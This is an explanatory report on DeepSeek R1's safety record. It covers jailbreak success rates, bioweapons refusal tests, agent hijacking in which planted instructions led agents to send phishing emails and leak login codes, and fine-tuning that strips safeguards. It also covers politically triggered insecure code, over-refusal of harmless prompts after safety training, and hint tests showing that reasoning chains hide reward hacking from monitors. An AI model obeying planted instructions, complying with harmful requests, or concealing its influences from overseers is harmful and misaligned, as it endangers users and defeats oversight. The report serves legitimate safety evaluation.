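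Bachwani gives the clearest numbers, but for a model with about one-eightieth of R1's parameters. The tests behind the 61% figure also covered factual errors, legal information and encouraging users to rely too much on AI, so it is not a rate of harmful compliance. Unit 42 also tested a distilled model. DeepSeek's later results for its filtered service give a strong reason to expect the web-hosted versions to respond differently, though Unit 42 saw no reason to expect this.

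Adversa AI tried only four attacks, too few to estimate a success rate, and its text and summary table are inconsistent about which models the attacks worked on. The comparison is still useful because all four attacks worked on an experimental reasoning model from Google as well as on R1 and Kimi 1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. None worked on o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Anthropic's bioweapons questions

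Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, made a more alarming claim about R1 on 5 February 2025 in a *ChinaTalk* interview with Schneider (2025). He said that Anthropic tests whether models can generate information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. According to Amodei, DeepSeek's model was the worst of basically any that Anthropic had tested, because "it had absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

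Amodei then qualified the claim: "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way". Amodei added that the danger might come later that year or the next, and advised DeepSeek to take it seriously. In Schneider's transcript, Amodei does not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested, how many questions it asked or how other models scored.

In September 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered written questions from members of a US House committee. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, reported a test of R1-0528, an updated R1 from May 2025, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as "concerning". R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark gave no count for the original R1 and wrote only that it rarely refused.

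These numbers support the direction of Amodei's claim but not its absolute wording, at least for the updated model. Anthropic's own models also did not refuse about half of the questions, so one of the committee's members overstated their record by writing that Claude "consistently" refuses such requests.

A model that answers a harmful request may still give no real help, because the answer may be wrong or leave out steps that a novice can't work out alone. A model that knew no biology and never refused would fail the test completely but be useless to an attacker. Testers can measure real help only by having experts grade the answers or by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine.

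Anthropic's verdict was much milder on this second question. Clark wrote that the R1 models did not have capabilities that "would create materially new national security risks", though they might still make an attacker's work easier. This is a notable concession from a competitor of DeepSeek, and Clark argued in the same set of answers for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how helpful R1's unsafe answers were. On policy questions that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely, two reward models each rated R1's answers as more helpful. In the phishing exercise, an AI judge gave R1 2.89 out of 5 for skill at manipulating the victim, against 2.17 for V3. Detailed, well-organized answers get higher scores on these measures, and nobody checked whether the advice would work.

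### The May 2025 update and the US government's tests

DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025. According to Caixin's *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* (2025), the company quietly posted the model on Hugging Face in the morning and announced it later that day. In the model card, the short document that accompanies the download, DeepSeek reported that accuracy on the 2025 AIME had risen from 70% to 87.5% and that the model now reasoned for longer, using an average of 23,000 tokens per question instead of 12,000. DeepSeek also reported fewer made-up facts and better function calling, which lets a model operate other software. The card included no safety tests and did not say whether the new version was any safer, although outsiders had shown four months earlier how easily R1's safeguards failed.

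The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarized the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models.

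CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In a hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in the material the agent reads, hoping that it will obey them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow the planted instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. Unlike a jailbreaker, who wants the harmful answer, the victim of a hijacking is an ordinary user whose agent follows someone else's instructions.

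Ticong also reported that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of through the developers' services. This can't be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those weights. If it is right for DeepSeek's models, CAISI tested them without the risk control system, so the comparison is uneven in the same way as DeepSeek's own. The fairest comparison would have been with gpt-oss, which has open weights, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the US models.

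The release was openly political. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", credited President Trump's AI Action Plan and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The summary also covered cost, performance and political narratives, and the US models came out ahead on each. This framing gives readers more reason to doubt Lutnick's conclusion than the jailbreak measurement, because CAISI's 94% is close to what Cisco had found and not far above the 85.9% that DeepSeek itself reported for R1 without the filter. Llama 3.1's 96% in the Cisco study shows that American models can also be easy to jailbreak.

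### Did the weakness last?

DeepSeek's later models refused harmful requests, but only undisguised ones. In the May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Struppek and colleagues, of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, found that the model blocked every harmful request they made directly. Three attacks got past its safeguards almost every time, and even the slowest took an attacker only about two and a half hours. The testers also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it could answer harmful requests in detail.

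The FAR.AI team tested the model through DeepSeek's official API, the paid service that developers connect to, rather than through downloaded weights, so a missing filter on a locally run copy can't explain the results. If DeepSeek had a filter on the API, it did not stop the attacks.

Another Chinese developer, Beijing-based Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), has done better. In July 2026, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, a model it judged probably the most capable with open weights at the time of its release. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

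CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build a working software exploit without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the US models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the biology answers were accurate.

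CAISI again ran the Chinese models without added filters and left the US developers' filters on, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Even so, GLM-5.2 resisted attacks that defeated DeepSeek's models. It reasons at length and has open weights, as R1 does, so neither feature makes R1's failure rate inevitable. Z.ai repeated one of DeepSeek's omissions by publishing no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards.

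## What did the open weights and visible reasoning let others find and change?

DeepSeek can change its online service at any time, but it can't recall the copies of R1 that people have downloaded, which run without its filter. By 3 February 2025, researchers at FAR.AI had used further training to undo the safeguards of one of the distilled models. DeepSeek didn't warn that this was possible until September 2025.

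### Removing the safeguards

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the distilled 70-billion-parameter R1 and three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Customers could fine-tune the closed models through the developers' own services. The team scored the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request and none scored above 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

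A high score does not guarantee useful help. One version of the distilled R1 scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. The team read the outputs of the version it reported and found them typically detailed. The team did not fine-tune the full R1, which is almost ten times as large.

Since the closed models failed in the same way, the study is poor evidence that open weights are uniquely easy to corrupt. But developers can do more to protect closed models. Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple output filter would have protected the closed models against their attack. OpenAI could add one to its service, but DeepSeek can't add one to a copy on someone else's computer.

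Murphy and colleagues therefore want developers to assess any model that others can fine-tune as if it will help with every request as well as it can. By that standard, the refusal rates in DeepSeek's safety report matter less than the dangerous-capability tests it left out, because refusal rates describe only unaltered copies of the model.

### Adding safeguards

One benefit of open release is that researchers could test R1 independently, without DeepSeek's filter or permission, and much of the evidence in this section depends on that access. People can also repair the model, and they can run it locally to keep their data private, a benefit that Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

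In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to make R1's distilled models safer. They read R1's chains of thought and found that these often identified a risk in a request, but R1 complied anyway. They then gave R1 harmful requests with an instruction to refuse if its reasoning identified a clear risk, and discarded any response that did not plainly refuse. They fine-tuned the distilled models on the remaining 15,000 examples, a third of which were responses to jailbreaks.

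| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, plain requests (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness, automated jailbreak (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 62.2 | 59.1 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Harmless prompts refused (%) | 8.4 | 88.8 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

The claim of safety "without Compromising Reasoning Capability" in the paper's subtitle is nearly right. Both models lost about one point on average across four tests of mathematics, science and coding. The larger drawback, shown in the last row, is the increase in refusals of safe prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe this increase as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a 7-billion-parameter model that refuses 89% of them. The prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. The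 training set consisted entirely of refusals, which probably explains the problem, and adding harmless questions with normal answers might reduce it.

RealSafe-R1 shows that outsiders can add safeguards with few resources. The FAR.AI result still matters, because someone who wants help with a crime will choose the original model, even though a hospital or a school may choose the repaired one. The argument about open release therefore depends on how much harm the original model makes possible. For R1 that was probably limited, if Anthropic was right that the R1 models created no materially new national security risk. A more capable model would carry a greater risk, and its developer could not reverse the release either.

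### Political censorship in the app and in the weights

DeepSeek's app also had a different kind of safeguard, a filter outside the model, and users soon noticed its effects. Fortune (2025) described how the app began typing an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied such filters by intercepting the traffic between their browser and five Chinese chatbot services. In March 2025 they sent each service 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The services blocked some questions on arrival and some answers during or after generation. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before the service withdrew it. The team tested DeepSeek's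 service with V3, not R1.

Downloading R1 removes this filter but not all of the censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the downloadable model also avoids sensitive subjects, typically by leaving its chain of thought empty and either refusing or reciting the Chinese government's position. Its dataset contains about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models had not flagged as unsafe. In 97% of these cases, R1 gave the government's position instead of openly refusing.

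*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the distilled 70-billion-parameter R1 censored criticism of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and that its forbidden topics differed substantially from those of Llama 3.3, the model it was built on. DeepSeek used only SFT to train the distilled models, so their censorship most likely came from DeepSeek's training samples, and safety RL can't be the only source of the censorship in R1.

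### How much does R1 censor?

R1 refused about 85% of 1,360 prompts on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, according to Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. This is the best-known early figure, and it comes from a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models. Promptfoo wrote some questions and used a model to expand them into the full set. It counted responses without reasoning as refusals, because R1's canned answers skip that step.

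This shortcut can overcount refusals. When Rager and colleagues checked 300 responses from the distilled model, half of them refusals, an empty chain of thought accompanied nearly every refusal but also some short, harmless answers. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Naseh and colleagues gave the 1,156 censored prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which refused around 83% of them. Many of these prompts asked for something most developers would consider unsafe, such as ways around legal restrictions. Only about 200 of Promptfoo's 1,360 prompts, or 14%, drew a refusal from R1 but not from o3-mini-high. Even so, the two models refused differently, as R1's refusals could include political claims absent from ordinary safety refusals, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

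The research project SpeechMap compared successive DeepSeek models on the same 50 China-related questions, in English, Chinese and Finnish. An AI judge classified each answer as complete, evasive or refused. According to China Media Project (2025), which analysed the data, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions in Chinese, the original R1 to 30%, and the May 2025 update, R1-0528, to 2%, or one question. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1.

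China Media Project suggests that political pressure explains the change. DeepSeek's founder attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February 2025, and by the end of that month 72 local governments were adapting the company's models. Chinese rules also require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The timing is consistent with this explanation but is only circumstantial evidence of DeepSeek's motives.

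Another possible explanation is that what a model learns in one language may not carry over to another. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reported that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less willing to answer such questions in Chinese than in English. The developer who ran that test, known online as xlr8harder, speculated that the cause was this kind of "generalization failure". It could account for part of the gap between R1's English and Chinese answers, but it can't easily account for the fall from 30% to 2%. The questions and the language stayed the same, so DeepSeek must have changed something in the training, whatever its reason.

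CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek and American models examined what the models asserted as well as what they declined to discuss. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American ones. The direction of this difference agrees with the other studies, but NIST's summary gives no underlying rates, so the comparison could be 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. The figure also combines R1 with two later models. Deciding which narratives are misleading requires judgment, and CAISI is an agency of a rival government.

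### Less secure code for politically sensitive users

The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was more likely to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained certain politically sensitive details. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the full R1, run from its raw weights so that no outside filter could interfere. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet", and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. Without them, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate was 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet.

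CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or about eight percentage points. Each description produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and one or two of 120 descriptions would show a rise that large by chance. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger when similar descriptions are considered together, because CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for those that mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and chance would not explain a pattern tied to those groups. An AI judge graded the code and agreed with a human about 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers.

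CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. If R1 learned to associate "Uyghurs" with something negative, the association might also affect the code it writes. Nobody has tested this on R1. A simpler possibility is that politically loaded words distract the model from the task, though this would not explain why mentioning particular groups has the effect.

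R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. When R1 refused, it had often already drawn up a detailed plan in its chain of thought.

### What Perplexity's R1 1776 showed

The AI search company Perplexity tried to train the censorship out of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics censored in China, and the company used a classifier to find 40,000 prompts about them. It then fine-tuned R1 on curated answers and released the result, R1 1776, with open weights.

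Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with a program that starts the model's chain of thought for it, prompts it to list sensitive subjects, and uses each subject it names to look for more. They found little political censorship until they quantized the model, which means storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. The quantized version again refused topics in line with CCP positions. Perplexity's own fixed set of test questions had not revealed this. Separately, the xlr8harder test showed that R1 1776 still refused many requests in Chinese.

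Perplexity's fine-tuning seems to have hidden much of the old behaviour without removing it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* similarly finds that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing. Censored models can also retain the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that changing the prompts drew more truthful answers from censored Chinese models, and that the strongest prompting methods also worked on R1-0528.

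### The chain of thought as research material

OpenAI kept o1's chain of thought private. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) points out that R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model to show its own. The researchers found that R1's reasoning follows a regular pattern. The model states the goal, breaks the problem down and reaches a provisional answer, then goes back over the problem, often several times. Many of these later passes repeat an approach R1 has already tried, which the researchers call rumination.

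R1 often reasons past the point where more reasoning helps, although longer answers had gone with higher accuracy during R1-Zero's training. On mathematics, each problem had a "sweet spot" for reasoning length, and accuracy fell substantially beyond it. R1 was also poor at keeping to a length limit given in the prompt. Its answers to moral and cultural questions varied with the language, and it reasoned for longer in English than in Chinese.

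Marjanović and colleagues also found R1 more likely than V3 to give harmful information. This agrees with DeepSeek's own jailbreak test but not with all of Zhou and colleagues' results.

### Does R1 say what influenced its answer?

A chain of thought is useful for safety only if it is at least partly faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. In the Falun Gong refusals, R1 wrote out a plan to help and then refused, which is a reason to doubt that its reasoning is faithful.

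Researchers usually measure faithfulness with a hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. Then they ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint's influence. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions it.

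Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran an early version of the hint test on R1. Their judge, another language model, required the reasoning to indicate that the hint changed the answer, not just mention the hint.

| Hint | R1 admits it (%) | Best non-reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59 | 13 |
| A long argument for one option | 34 | 2 |
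| A black square beside the "right" option | 25 | 3 |
| A false record of the model's own earlier answer | 6 | 0 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0 | Near 0 |

DeepSeek-V3 acknowledged the professor hint only 7% of the time, so R1's training improved this greatly. Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from how the models were rewarded. Developers often train ordinary assistants with reward models that read the whole response and may prefer a confident argument to one that admits deferring to someone else. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it favoured responses that concealed the hint. DeepSeek rewarded most of R1's reasoning for the final answer alone, which left R1 free to mention whatever it was using. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models that developers use.

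Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it used six kinds of hint, and R1 mentioned using them 39% of the time, compared with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. In another part of the study, models that learned during RL to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, which suggests that reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to catch reward hacking.

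Young then tested R1 and 11 other open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young offers several reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of admissions, and the hosted copy of R1 may have changed. On the same responses, a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, put R1 at 94.8%. R1 therefore has no single faithfulness rate, and its rate in one study can't be compared with another model's rate in a different study. Within Young's test, R1 ranked fifth of 12, behind the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale at 89.9%.

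The type of hint also affected how often models acknowledged it. Young found that, across the 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of hints described as stolen from an answer key but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor that reads R1's reasoning may therefore catch obvious misconduct but miss subtler influences. All these tests use artificial hints, and R1 may behave differently in ordinary work.

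Visible reasoning can be useful even when it is imperfect. In a rough keyword count, Young found that R1 mentioned the hint in 95.5% of its chains of thought but in only 72.5% of its final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%, so a user who saw only that model's answers would not have learned about the hint.
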